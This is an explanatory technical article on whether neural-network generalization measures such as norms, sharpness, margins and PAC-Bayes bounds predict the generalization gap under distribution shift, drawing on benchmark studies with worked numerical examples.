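# Do measures that predict the in-distribution generalization gap also predict the gap under distribution shift?

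## Two kinds of generalization gap and the measures meant to predict them

A generalization measure is a number that researchers compute from a trained model and its training data to rank models by how well they will do on new data. Examples include the overall size of a neural network's weights and how fast the network's error grows when those weights change slightly. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures, and Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 on more than 10,000 networks. Like most such tests, theirs used new data of the same kind as the training data. Models in use often receive data of a different kind, and a measure that ranks models well in these tests may or may not rank them well on that data.

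Engineers building a self-driving car might train a neural network on many camera images, each labeled with the right answer (pedestrian, cyclist, empty road). These images are the training data. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until the loss is low. The loss is a score for how badly the network's answers fit the right ones. The engineers hold back some images from the same drives as test data. The network has never seen them, but the same cameras took them on the same streets in the same weather, so both sets come from one distribution. If every drive took place on a clear day and the car then goes out at night or in snow, the distribution changes. This is called distribution shift, and *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) opens with night and bad weather as examples. The distribution the network learned from is the source, and the changed one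 is the target.

### The gaps and how they add up

Three accuracies matter here: on the training data, on test data from the source, and on data from the target. Researchers combine them into four quantities:

- The in-distribution gap is training accuracy minus source test accuracy.
- The train-to-shifted gap is training accuracy minus target accuracy.
- The shift drop is source test accuracy minus target accuracy.
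- The shifted error is the error rate on the target, with nothing subtracted.

The gaps fit together exactly, because the source test accuracy cancels:

$$\underbrace{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{shifted}}}_{\text{train-to-shifted gap}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{test}})}_{\text{in-distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{shifted}})}_{\text{shift drop}}$$

Here are three invented models, with all values in percent or percentage points.

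| Model | Training | Test | Shifted | In-distribution gap | Shift drop | Train-to-shifted gap | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 95 | 75 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 100 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 14 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 99 | 85 | 70 | 14 | 15 | 29 | 30 |

Suppose that some measure ranks the in-distribution gaps perfectly: lowest for A, then B, then C. How well does it rank the other gaps? The usual yardstick is a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models and ignores the size of the differences. Kendall's tau does this pair by pair. Each pair that the two orderings put the same way round counts +1, each pair that they put opposite ways counts −1, a tie counts 0, and tau is the average:

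- **A and B.** The measure puts A below B. The train-to-shifted gap has them the other way round (25 against 22), and so does the shift drop (20 against 14). Both score −1.
- **A and C.** The measure puts A below C. The train-to-shifted gap agrees (25 against 29) and scores +1. The shift drop disagrees (20 against 15) and scores −1.
- **B and C.** The measure puts B below C. The train-to-shifted gap agrees (22 against 29), and so does the shift drop, narrowly (14 against 15). Both score +1.

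For the train-to-shifted gap, then, tau is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. For the shift drop it is (−1 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3. A measure with a perfect record on the source is mildly useful for one quantity and mildly misleading for the other, on the same three models and the same shift. (Three models allow only four values of tau without ties, so the example shows what can happen, not how often.)

Spearman's rho and the sign error are also common. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the ranks, which here is 0.5 for the train-to-shifted gap and −0.5 for the shift drop. The sign error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is 1/3 for the train-to-shifted gap and 2/3 for the shift drop. A sign error of 0.5 is chance level.

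When tau is computed over every pair of models, a measure can score fairly well by tracking a single hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth, batch size or learning rate). Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth perfectly and orders networks of equal depth at random. It would reach a tau of 0.362 in their collection. They therefore also compute tau within small groups of models that differ in only one hyperparameter and average the results. On this "granulated" version, written Ψ, the depth-only measure falls to 0.11.

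### Why the choice of gap matters

Part of any success with the train-to-shifted gap comes from its definition. Suppose the shift costs every model exactly 20 points. The train-to-shifted gap is then the in-distribution gap plus 20, and a measure that ranks the in-distribution gaps perfectly gets a tau of 1 under shift as well, although it contains no information about the shift at all. More generally, for any measure μ,

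$$\mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \text{train-to-shifted gap}) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \text{in-distribution gap}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\mu, \text{shift drop}),$$

where Cov is the covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise and fall together. The built-in share is large when models differ a lot in their in-distribution gaps and little in their shift drops. When the shift drops vary far more, it hardly counts. Kendall's tau doesn't split into a neat sum like this, but the same thing happens to it.

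The shift drop is the stricter test because it is calculated without training accuracy. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) compute both quantities for image classifiers tested on corrupted images, and the measures generally predict the shift drop less well. This would be expected if the in-distribution gap accounts for some of the correlation.

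Some of the shift drop may have nothing to do with a changed distribution. If researchers have tuned their models against the same source test set for years, accuracy on that set may be too high. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) separates this "adaptivity gap" from the "distribution gap" by comparing a decade of image classifiers on old and new test sets. If reuse of the test set had caused the drops, the later models, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new images. They gained more than expected, so the drops came mainly from the change in distribution.

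Papers don't use the term "generalization gap" consistently. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), it means the expected loss on one distribution minus the expected loss on another, which is the shift drop in units of loss. Cha and colleagues use it for the error on the target and, in one theorem, for the difference between a model's target loss and the best target loss that any weights could achieve. Nakai and colleagues use the train-to-shifted gap as their main quantity. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a measure and both be right, as with the 1/3 and −1/3 above.

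A model can have small gaps and still be inaccurate. Suppose a model D scores 60% on the training data, 58% on the test data and 45% on the target. Its in-distribution gap is 2 points, its shift drop 13 and its train-to-shifted gap 15. All three are smaller than those of A, B and C, yet D is wrong on 55% of the target. Nakai and colleagues warn that, in their own experiment, picking the model with the smallest train-to-shifted gap can favor one that is less accurate on both source and target. This problem mostly disappears if every model fits its training data almost perfectly, because training accuracy is then nearly constant and the train-to-shifted gap ranks models in nearly the same order as the shifted error. Jiang and colleagues trained their networks to a fixed low loss, with training accuracy above 99%, so the in-distribution gap in their study is close to the test error.

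### The families of measures

Most of the formulas below follow the appendix of Jiang and colleagues' paper. Throughout, $w$ stands for all the weights of a network, $W_i$ for the weights of layer $i$ out of $d$ layers, $W_i^0$ for that layer's random starting weights, and $L(w)$ for the training loss. A low value of a measure should mean a small in-distribution gap, except for the margin, where a high value should mean a small gap.

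The oldest idea is to count parameters. For a network of convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters over an image), the count is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} k_i^2\, c_{i-1}(c_i+1),$$

with $k_i$ the filter width and $c_i$ the number of output channels. Behind it stands the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. A good fit to the training data is weak evidence if the model could have fitted any labels whatsoever, so fewer parameters ought to mean a smaller gap. Large networks often generalize better than small ones, however, as Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, point out.

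Norm measures replace the number of weights with their size. The simplest is the squared l2 norm, the sum of the squares of all weights, $\sum_i \|W_i\|_F^2$. Distance from initialization, $\sum_i \|W_i - W_i^0\|_F^2$, starts from the thought that a network that ended up near its random starting point had only a limited set of functions within reach. The spectral norm $\|W_i\|_2$ is the most by which layer $i$ can stretch any input. Multiplying these across layers limits how far apart the network can push two similar inputs, and the main part of the spectral measure is

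$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_j-W_j^0\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2},$$

where γ is the margin, explained below. In each case the hope was that small weights make for a simple, slowly varying function, with little room to memorize accidents of the training set.

In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones to zero, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the l2 norm of the weights but not the network's outputs. The path norm stays the same. To compute it, one squares every weight, feeds the network an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs. The result is a sum over all routes from input to output of the squared product of the weights along each route, so the doubling and halving cancel.

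Margins look at the answers instead of the weights. For a training image $x$ whose right class is $y$, the output margin is

$$\gamma(x) = f_w(x)[y] - \max_{j\neq y} f_w(x)[j],$$

the score of the right class minus the score of the best wrong one. (Other versions measure how far the image lies from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes.) Jiang and colleagues take the 10th percentile over the training set, a steadier stand-in for the smallest margin, and use $1/\gamma^2$ as the measure. If the right class wins comfortably on the training images, small differences in a new image shouldn't overturn the result. But doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin and leaves every answer alone, which is why many measures divide a norm by a margin instead of using the margin by itself.

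Sharpness is about how the training loss behaves near the weights that training arrived at. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, search for the worst small change:

$$100\times\frac{\max_{\delta} L(w+\delta) - L(w)}{1+L(w)}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon\,(|w_i|+1).$$

The constant ε sets how far the search may go. Average-case sharpness uses random changes instead. *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) gives the two versions side by side, and in their simplest form they are

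$$S_{\text{worst}} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta) - L(w), \qquad S_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\rho^2 I)}\,L(w+\delta) - L(w).$$

Worst-case and average-case sharpness can rank two networks in opposite orders. Close to a minimum, worst-case sharpness depends on the curvature in the steepest direction, and average-case sharpness depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If one network has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in 99 others, and another has a curvature of 2 in all 100, the first is fifty times as sharp in the worst case (100 against 2) but half as sharp on average (100 against 200). Real networks can have similarly uneven curvature. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around the sharp solutions they studied rose steeply only within a small subspace, on the order of 5% of the whole space, and stayed fairly flat in most other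 directions.

Keskar and colleagues explain the benefit of flatness by description length. Weights in a flat region can be written down with low precision, because rounding them hardly affects the loss, whereas weights at a sharp minimum need many digits. An old principle in statistics holds that models with shorter descriptions generalize better. It is less settled how closely sharpness should track generalization. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) separates a strong hypothesis, that the two are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well but some sharp ones may too. A low rank correlation is evidence against the strong hypothesis but doesn't refute the weak one. Rescaling layers can also change sharpness without changing the network's outputs. The usual fix is adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation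 to the size of the weight.

PAC-Bayes measures combine distance and flatness, and they come out of a theorem. Choose a distribution $P$ over weights before seeing the data, and a distribution $Q$ afterwards. With probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{error}] \le \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(m/\eta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

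KL is a standard measure of how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $P$ is random noise of size σ around the starting weights $w^0$, and $Q$ is the same noise around the trained weights $w$, the KL term becomes $\|w-w^0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Jiang and colleagues find the largest σ at which the noisy network still gets, on average, at most 10% of the training data wrong. Up to constants, the measure is then $\|w-w^0\|^2/(4\sigma^2)$. If two networks have moved equally far but one tolerates twice as much noise, its value is a quarter of the other's. The measure is appealing because the theorem links it directly to error on new data, though only new data from the source.

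Gradient measures track how steep the loss is rather than how curved it is. The gradient norm is the size of $\nabla_w L$, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, averaged over batches of data. A related measure is the variance of the gradient between examples at the end of training, which Jiang and colleagues describe as capturing a kind of flatness. Both should be small when training has settled at a stable point.

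One can also take the slope with respect to the input. Novak and colleagues use the Jacobian $J(x)$, the table of how much each class probability changes when each pixel changes, and average its norm $\|J(x)\|_F$ over many images. The norm has a direct meaning. Add random noise Δ of variance $s^2$ to every pixel, and the expected squared change in the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\|^2 \approx s^2\,\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

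A network whose output changes little around its training images should give the same answer to similar new ones. Novak and colleagues measure this sensitivity at test images without using the labels, so their measure needs slightly more than the training data. Nakai and colleagues use a closely related measure, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and compute it only on source data. They note that it is relevant to corrupted images, since a corruption is a change to the input.

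Measures with the same name can be calculated quite differently. For convolutional networks, the "path norm" of Nakai and colleagues is the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights), which doesn't involve paths through the network. Their basic "sharpness" is the rise in loss after one step uphill, whereas Jiang and colleagues search for the largest perturbation that the network can tolerate. When two studies disagree about the path norm, it is worth checking whether they used the same formula before attributing the disagreement to distribution shift.

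### Why flatness looked promising under shift

There is an explicit argument that flatness should also help under distribution shift. The test loss, as a function of the weights, can be pictured as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. This shift raises the loss substantially at a sharp minimum but barely changes it at a flat one. Cha and colleagues reasoned that a changed distribution alters the loss function more than a fresh sample from the source does, and they conjectured that flat minima would have a larger advantage over sharp ones under shift. They also proved a bound on the target error in which one term is the worst training loss in a small neighborhood of the weights.

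The argument assumes that the shift affects the loss roughly as a small change of weights would, and a shift from day to night may not. A measure's value can also depend on the inputs used to compute it. Novak and colleagues point out that the function $x^3\sin(x)$ looks far more complicated than $x$, yet is nearly constant between −0.01 and 0.01. Similarly, they found that the output of a network that reads handwritten digits was much more stable near the training images than away from them. They advise taking the input region into account when comparing models by such a property, and a measure computed on daylight images covers only the daylight region.

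## What the measures predict when training and test data match

The measures have a mixed record even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In one comparison of 2,187 networks, the best measure correctly ranked about three-quarters of the pairs of networks by generalization gap, while several others ranked most pairs incorrectly. A measure's score under distribution shift is hard to interpret without these figures, since a measure that already fails without a shift has little predictive power that a shift could reduce.

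### A benchmark of 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues chose seven hyperparameters and gave each three values, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. For each combination they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The hyperparameters were:

- depth (2, 4 or 8 blocks of layers)
- width
- batch size (32, 64 or 128 images per training step)
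- learning rate (the size of each step)
- the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps)
- dropout (the share of units that training switches off at random: 0, 25 or 50%)
- weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero)

They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, bringing the total to more than 10,000 networks.

Each run stopped when the training loss reached 0.01. If every run had lasted the same number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap quite well. Jiang and colleagues left out data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalize better but often can't reach the target loss, so a measure could score well just by distinguishing which networks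 were trained with it.

In this collection, the granulated score Ψ first averages tau over the 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks that differ only in hyperparameter $i$, and then averages the seven results:

$$\psi_i=\frac{1}{729}\sum_{\theta_{-i}}\tau\Big(\{(\mu(\theta),g(\theta)):\theta_i\in\Theta_i\}\Big),\qquad \Psi=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i .$$

Here μ is the measure, $g$ is the in-distribution gap, $\Theta_i$ is the set of three values for hyperparameter $i$, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the setting of the other six. For example, the parameter count changes only with depth and width, so ψ is 0 for the other five hyperparameters. ψ is −0.909 for depth and −0.171 for width, so Ψ, the average over all seven, is −0.154.

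| Measure | τ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, CIFAR-10 | Ψ, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Spectral measure | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.46 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.22 |
| Squared l2 norm | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from initialization | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes, distance from zero | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
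| Worst-case sharpness, combined with the l2 norm | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Worst-case adaptive sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Adaptive sharpness did best. Its tau of 0.48 means that it ordered about 74% of all pairs correctly. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to the true gaps and ranked the networks by the result. This "oracle" reached a Ψ of 0.49 and a tau of 0.71. Adaptive sharpness is therefore about as informative as the noisy gaps when only one hyperparameter changes, but clearly worse at comparing networks that differ in several ways at once.

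The two PAC-Bayes rows differ only in where the distance is measured from. The score is close to zero when the distance is measured from the random starting weights, as in the formula given earlier, and 0.36 when it is measured from zero. Without the distance, the measure includes only the noise that the network tolerates, and the score is 0.35. So flatness accounts for nearly all of the 0.36 score, although the theorem behind the measure needs both flatness and distance.

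### Why larger networks and larger norms had smaller gaps

The parameter count has a negative score because deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, and so did wider ones, though less consistently.

The results for norms are more puzzling, because small weights were supposed to mean a simple function. Distance from initialization has a ψ of −0.83 for dropout, −0.72 for the learning rate and −0.67 for weight decay. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, and Jiang and colleagues infer that it also makes the norms grow. That would make the correlation negative whatever effect the norm itself has on generalization. The learning rate may work the same way, since larger steps can carry the weights farther from their starting point, and higher rates also went with smaller gaps in this collection. The correlation stayed negative when Jiang and colleagues looked only at networks without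 weight decay, so it can't be explained solely by weight decay pulling the weights toward zero and therefore away from where they started.

The spectral measure has a further problem with depth, where its ψ is −0.91. It multiplies one factor per layer, so its value can grow rapidly as layers are added while the gap shrinks. The way a formula handles depth can determine the sign of ψ. The product of spectral norms alone also scores −0.91 for depth, while a variant that combines the same norms differently across depth scores +0.91. These two measures have identical scores on the other six hyperparameters.

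A measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order is still informative, because one could reverse the ranking, but this is risky under distribution shift. If large norms predict small gaps only because dropout enlarges norms and also helps on source images, the prediction relies on dropout helping just as much on the target. If dropout doesn't help there, the correlation could vanish or change sign, even though no network's weights have changed.

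### Margins at several layers

The output margin predicted the generalization gap poorly in the benchmark. Its inverse has a Ψ of 0.12 in the main results and −0.12 in the appendix, where every entry in the row has the opposite sign, so the direction of the relationship is also unclear.

An earlier predictor built on margins had done far better. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, measured margins at the input and at three hidden layers, and used the whole distribution of margins over the training set. If $x^l$ is the network's internal representation of an image at layer $l$, $i$ the right class and $j$ the best wrong one, the normalized margin is

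$$\hat d(x^l)=\frac{f_i(x^l)-f_j(x^l)}{\|\nabla_{x^l}f_i(x^l)-\nabla_{x^l}f_j(x^l)\|_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu(x^l)}} .$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the other classes. Dividing it by how fast that lead changes gives an approximate distance to the decision boundary. The last factor divides by the spread of the representations at that layer, where $\nu$ is their total variance, so doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's has no effect. Five statistics (the quartiles and two values marking the extremes) at each of the four layers give 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on their logarithms then predicts the gap.

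The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.94 for 216 convolutional networks and 0.87 for 216 residual networks (deeper networks with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in the gap that a regression explains, reduced somewhat for the number of inputs. For networks held out of the fitting, R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96, respectively. A regression using only output margins normalized by spectral norms reached just 0.73 on the convolutional networks.

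An R² of 0.94 and a Ψ of 0.12 aren't directly comparable, however, because the regression learns 21 coefficients from networks whose gaps are already known, whereas the measures in the 2019 benchmark rank networks without any such fitting. The earlier networks also differed greatly in how well they fitted the training data, because Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues created small gaps by regularizing some networks so heavily that their training accuracy fell. The hidden layers do seem to matter, especially in residual networks on CIFAR-10, where statistics from the single best layer gave an adjusted R² of 0.44 instead of 0.87. But the coefficients are fitted to gaps on the source, so they don't show how margins relate to the gap on a target.

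### Averages and worst cases

An average like Ψ can hide a consistent failure. If a measure misorders 10% of pairs in nine situations and 100% in a tenth, its average error is only 19%, even though reversing its ranking would give better predictions in the tenth situation.

In 2020, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that a theory of generalization is only as good as its worst prediction. They worked with coupled networks, two networks whose settings differ in one respect only: learning rate, depth, width, size of the training set, or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They call each such pair of settings an environment. With ten random seeds for each setting, an environment yields 100 pairs of networks. If $C$ is the measure and $G$ the gap, the sign error in environment $e$ is

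$$\mathrm{SE}(e)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\mathrm{sgn}(G'-G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C'-C)\big],$$

where the prime marks the second network of the pair. This is again the share of pairs in the wrong order. Averaging over environments would give a close relative of Ψ: on this scale, the 0.52 of adaptive sharpness corresponds to an average sign error of 0.24. Dziugaite and colleagues take the maximum over environments instead.

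By that standard none of the 24 measures they tested beat a coin flip. For every measure there was at least one environment in which it got the direction wrong every time. The standard is severe, since a single bad environment is enough to fail, so they also looked at each kind of change separately:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would shrink the gap. Some bounds built on Frobenius norms grew with more data instead, mainly in shallow, narrow networks.
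- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A PAC-Bayes flatness measure did better than most and handled a change from 3 to 4 layers well, but it failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 1. Width hardly affected the gap in these networks, and only 328 of 4,000 environments had differences larger than the noise.
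- **Learning rate.** Norm measures did better than the others.

Some of these results contradict the earlier benchmark. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance on average when depth changed, whereas adaptive sharpness had a ψ of 0.82 for depth in the networks of Jiang and colleagues. Most of those earlier networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, the two studies covered different ranges of depth and width, and Dziugaite and colleagues discarded differences within the noise. In both studies, the path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness had decent average results, and spectral measures had poor ones. Even without a shift, then, a measure's score depends partly on which networks it ranks.

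They use a simpler model, the support vector machine, to show how a measure can predict error without causing it. Among the planes that separate two classes of training points with a score of at least 1 on the correct side, it picks the one with the smallest weight norm $\|w\|$. If the $n$ training points lie at most ρ from the origin, the error on new data from the source is provably at most of order $\rho\|w\|/n$. Doubling the weights after training doubles this bound but leaves the plane and every answer unchanged. The norm was informative only because training chose the smallest one possible, and well-separated classes both allow a small norm and are easy to classify. This calls for caution under distribution shift, because the norm reflects how well separated the source data were, and the target data may be separated quite differently.

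(Switching from CIFAR-10 to SVHN isn't a distribution shift in this sense. The training and test data change together, and the gap remains an in-distribution gap.)

### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent work starts from a less favorable view of ordinary sharpness, which often correlates weakly with generalization in modern networks. (The case of transformers comes later.) One response is to change what sharpness measures. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, argue that the unevenness of the curvature matters more than its overall level. They take the curvatures $\lambda_i$ of the loss in its principal directions, divide each by their sum to get shares $p_i$, and compute

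$$-H_\alpha=-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^{\alpha},$$

the negative of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The order α controls how much weight the largest shares get. Take the two networks from earlier, one with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0 in 99 others, the other with 2 in all 100. With α = 2, the first has a Rényi sharpness of log 1 = 0 and the second of log 0.01 ≈ −4.6, so the first is sharper. If every curvature in either network were ten times as large, its value wouldn't change.

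Zhang and colleagues tested it on residual networks and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (200 classes). They also tested it on 56 larger vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and on 72 networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. They measured only in-distribution gaps, and report that it correlated with them more strongly than any rival measure they tried, including the trace of the curvature, the PAC-Bayes flatness measure and adaptive sharpness. Part of this advantage may arise because they looked at the gaps first and then used the value of α with the highest correlation for each plot, though they gave rival sharpness measures a similar choice of perturbation size. They recommend 0.5 and 1.5 as values that work well across tasks, and fixing one of these in advance would make a stricter test.

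Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspect that earlier studies lost information by squeezing sharpness and size into one formula. They keep the two numbers apart and compare only those pairs of networks in which one network is lower on both. That network should have the smaller gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it doesn't:

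$$\mathrm{PCR}=\frac{\#\{S_i<S_j,\;C_i<C_j,\;\mathrm{gap}_i>\mathrm{gap}_j\}}{\#\{S_i<S_j,\;C_i<C_j\}} .$$

Here $S$ is sharpness and $C$ is complexity, meaning the size of the weights or of the function. This is in effect a sign error for the pairs on which the two numbers agree.

They tried 16 combinations, and two choices made most of the difference. The first was how far to move the weights when measuring sharpness. "Local" sharpness is the curvature at the trained weights, while "wide" sharpness is the average rise in loss over random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of half the size of each weight. The second was whether to measure complexity by the norm of the weights or by a function norm, which is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of reference inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. The function norm depends only on what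 the network computes. The table gives contradiction rates, in percent, for average-case adaptive sharpness.

| Networks | Local, weight norm | Wide, weight norm | Wide, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 without batch normalization | 49.5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| VGG13 without batch normalization | 61.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| WideResNet without batch normalization | 51.0 | 40.0 | 31.3 |
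| Four architectures pooled | 65.6 | 29.9 | 2.1 |

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, and the names refer to standard image-classification architectures. These results are much better than the 2019 benchmark would suggest, except on the WideResNet, where the method clearly fails. But the rate excludes every pair in which one network is flatter and the other is less complex, because the method makes no prediction for those pairs. This makes it an easier test than tau or the ordinary sign error.

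In their main results, Cheng and colleagues pool networks trained on different datasets, and wide sharpness with the function norm still has a contradiction rate of at most 3%. These results don't test distribution shift, because each network's gap is its test loss minus its training loss on its own dataset.

The third new measure is mainly an advance in computation. Curvature is expensive to calculate, and researchers usually estimate its sum over all directions by random sampling. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact formula for the last layer of convolutional networks that average their features over the image before classifying it. For one image, the sum of the curvatures is

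$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\Big(\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\Big)\,\|\bar\phi\|^2,$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$ and $\bar\phi$ is the average feature vector. Their flatness measure also multiplies in the squared size of each class's filter, to offset rescaling of the weights. In a test with 50 filters and a batch of 30 random inputs, the formula took 0.005 seconds, against 0.56 for standard automatic differentiation and 3.7 for random sampling, and its error was several hundred times smaller than that of sampling.

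Taleghani and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between the measure and the gap. In the formula, flatness at this layer also depends closely on confidence. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 make the first factor 0.18, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 make it about 0.02. With the same features, a network therefore looks about nine times flatter if it is more confident on the images used to compute the measure. The paper's definition of the gap and its bound on it both assume that new data come from the source, where confidence on the training images may well be a useful sign of generalization, but on a target a network can be just as confident and still be wrong.

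## Models tested on unseen image domains

A classifier trained on photographs may later have to recognize the same kinds of objects in sketches. Its error on new photographs predicts its error on sketches fairly well. In a study of about 12,000 classifiers, neither the path norm nor sharpness noticeably improved on this kind of prediction, and all the measures that did required images from the new domain.

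### A study of 12,000 classifiers

Surprisingly, ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss on the source data, did about as well on the DomainBed benchmark as the best of the many algorithms designed to help models cope with unseen domains. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) therefore investigated what distinguishes the ordinarily trained models that do well on a new domain from those that don't.

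The experiments used three DomainBed datasets. RotatedMNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees. PACS contains photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes, and VLCS combines photographs from four older collections. Each angle, style or collection counts as a domain. The models were trained on some of the domains, pooled into one source, and tested on the remaining domains as targets.

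For each choice of training domains, Vedantam and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of learning rate and batch size, plus weight decay and dropout for PACS and VLCS. The digit classifiers were convolutional networks with 386,000 parameters. For PACS and VLCS, they fine-tuned a residual network of about 25 million parameters that had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Every run lasted 5,000 steps. They used half of the target images to compute the measures that require target data and the other half to measure the error.

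Vedantam and colleagues tested how well each measure predicted the shifted error, rather than a gap. This makes source error (the error on held-out source images) an obvious baseline for every other measure, because a model that classifies poorly on the source will usually classify poorly elsewhere too. They scored each measure by its Spearman's rho with shifted error, averaged over the environments. They reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with shifted error, so their values of rho show the strength of a relationship but not its direction.

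### Why the Ben-David bound predicts poorly

Before trying measures such as the path norm, Vedantam and colleagues tested the best-known theory of the problem, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007. It limits the shifted error $\varepsilon_T$ of a classifier $c$ by a sum of three terms:

$$\varepsilon_T(c)\le \varepsilon_S(c)+d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\{\varepsilon_T(h)+\varepsilon_S(h)\}.$$

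The first term is the source error. The second, the divergence, reflects how easily a classifier from the family $\mathcal H$ can tell source images from target images. Vedantam and colleagues estimated it by training a linear classifier on a network's last-layer features to separate the two domains, then measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. The third term, λ, is the joint error, which is the lowest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ could have on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both domains, so success on the target is unlikely.

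In the trained networks, λ was mostly small but the divergence was large. Suppose a network has a source error of 0.05 and a joint error of 0.05, and the linear classifier separates the domains with an accuracy of 0.95. The bound is then 1.05, which is higher than any possible error rate. The theory still holds, since the shifted error is below the bound, but the bound doesn't help predict that error.

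A small example, adapted from one in the paper, shows why easily separated domains needn't be a problem. Two source points lie at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and two target points lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). In both domains, the left point belongs to one class and the right point to the other. A horizontal line separates the domains perfectly, so the divergence is as large as it can be, yet a vertical line through the middle classifies all four points correctly. A slanted line through (0.5, 1) and (1.5, −1) also classifies both source points correctly, but it puts both target points on the same side and so misclassifies one. The two classifiers have the same source error, divergence and λ, so the bound is the same for both, although their shifted errors are 0 and 50%.

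Real networks each learn their own features, so the divergence does differ between them, but it still ranked them poorly. With all three terms, the bound had a rho of 0.215 with shifted error. Two versions with a more elaborate divergence, based on whether two classifiers can disagree on one domain while agreeing on the other, reached about 0.5. Much of that came from λ, which isn't available in practice because it requires the target labels. Without λ, their correlations fell to 0.152 and 0.136, and the basic bound's fell to 0.027.

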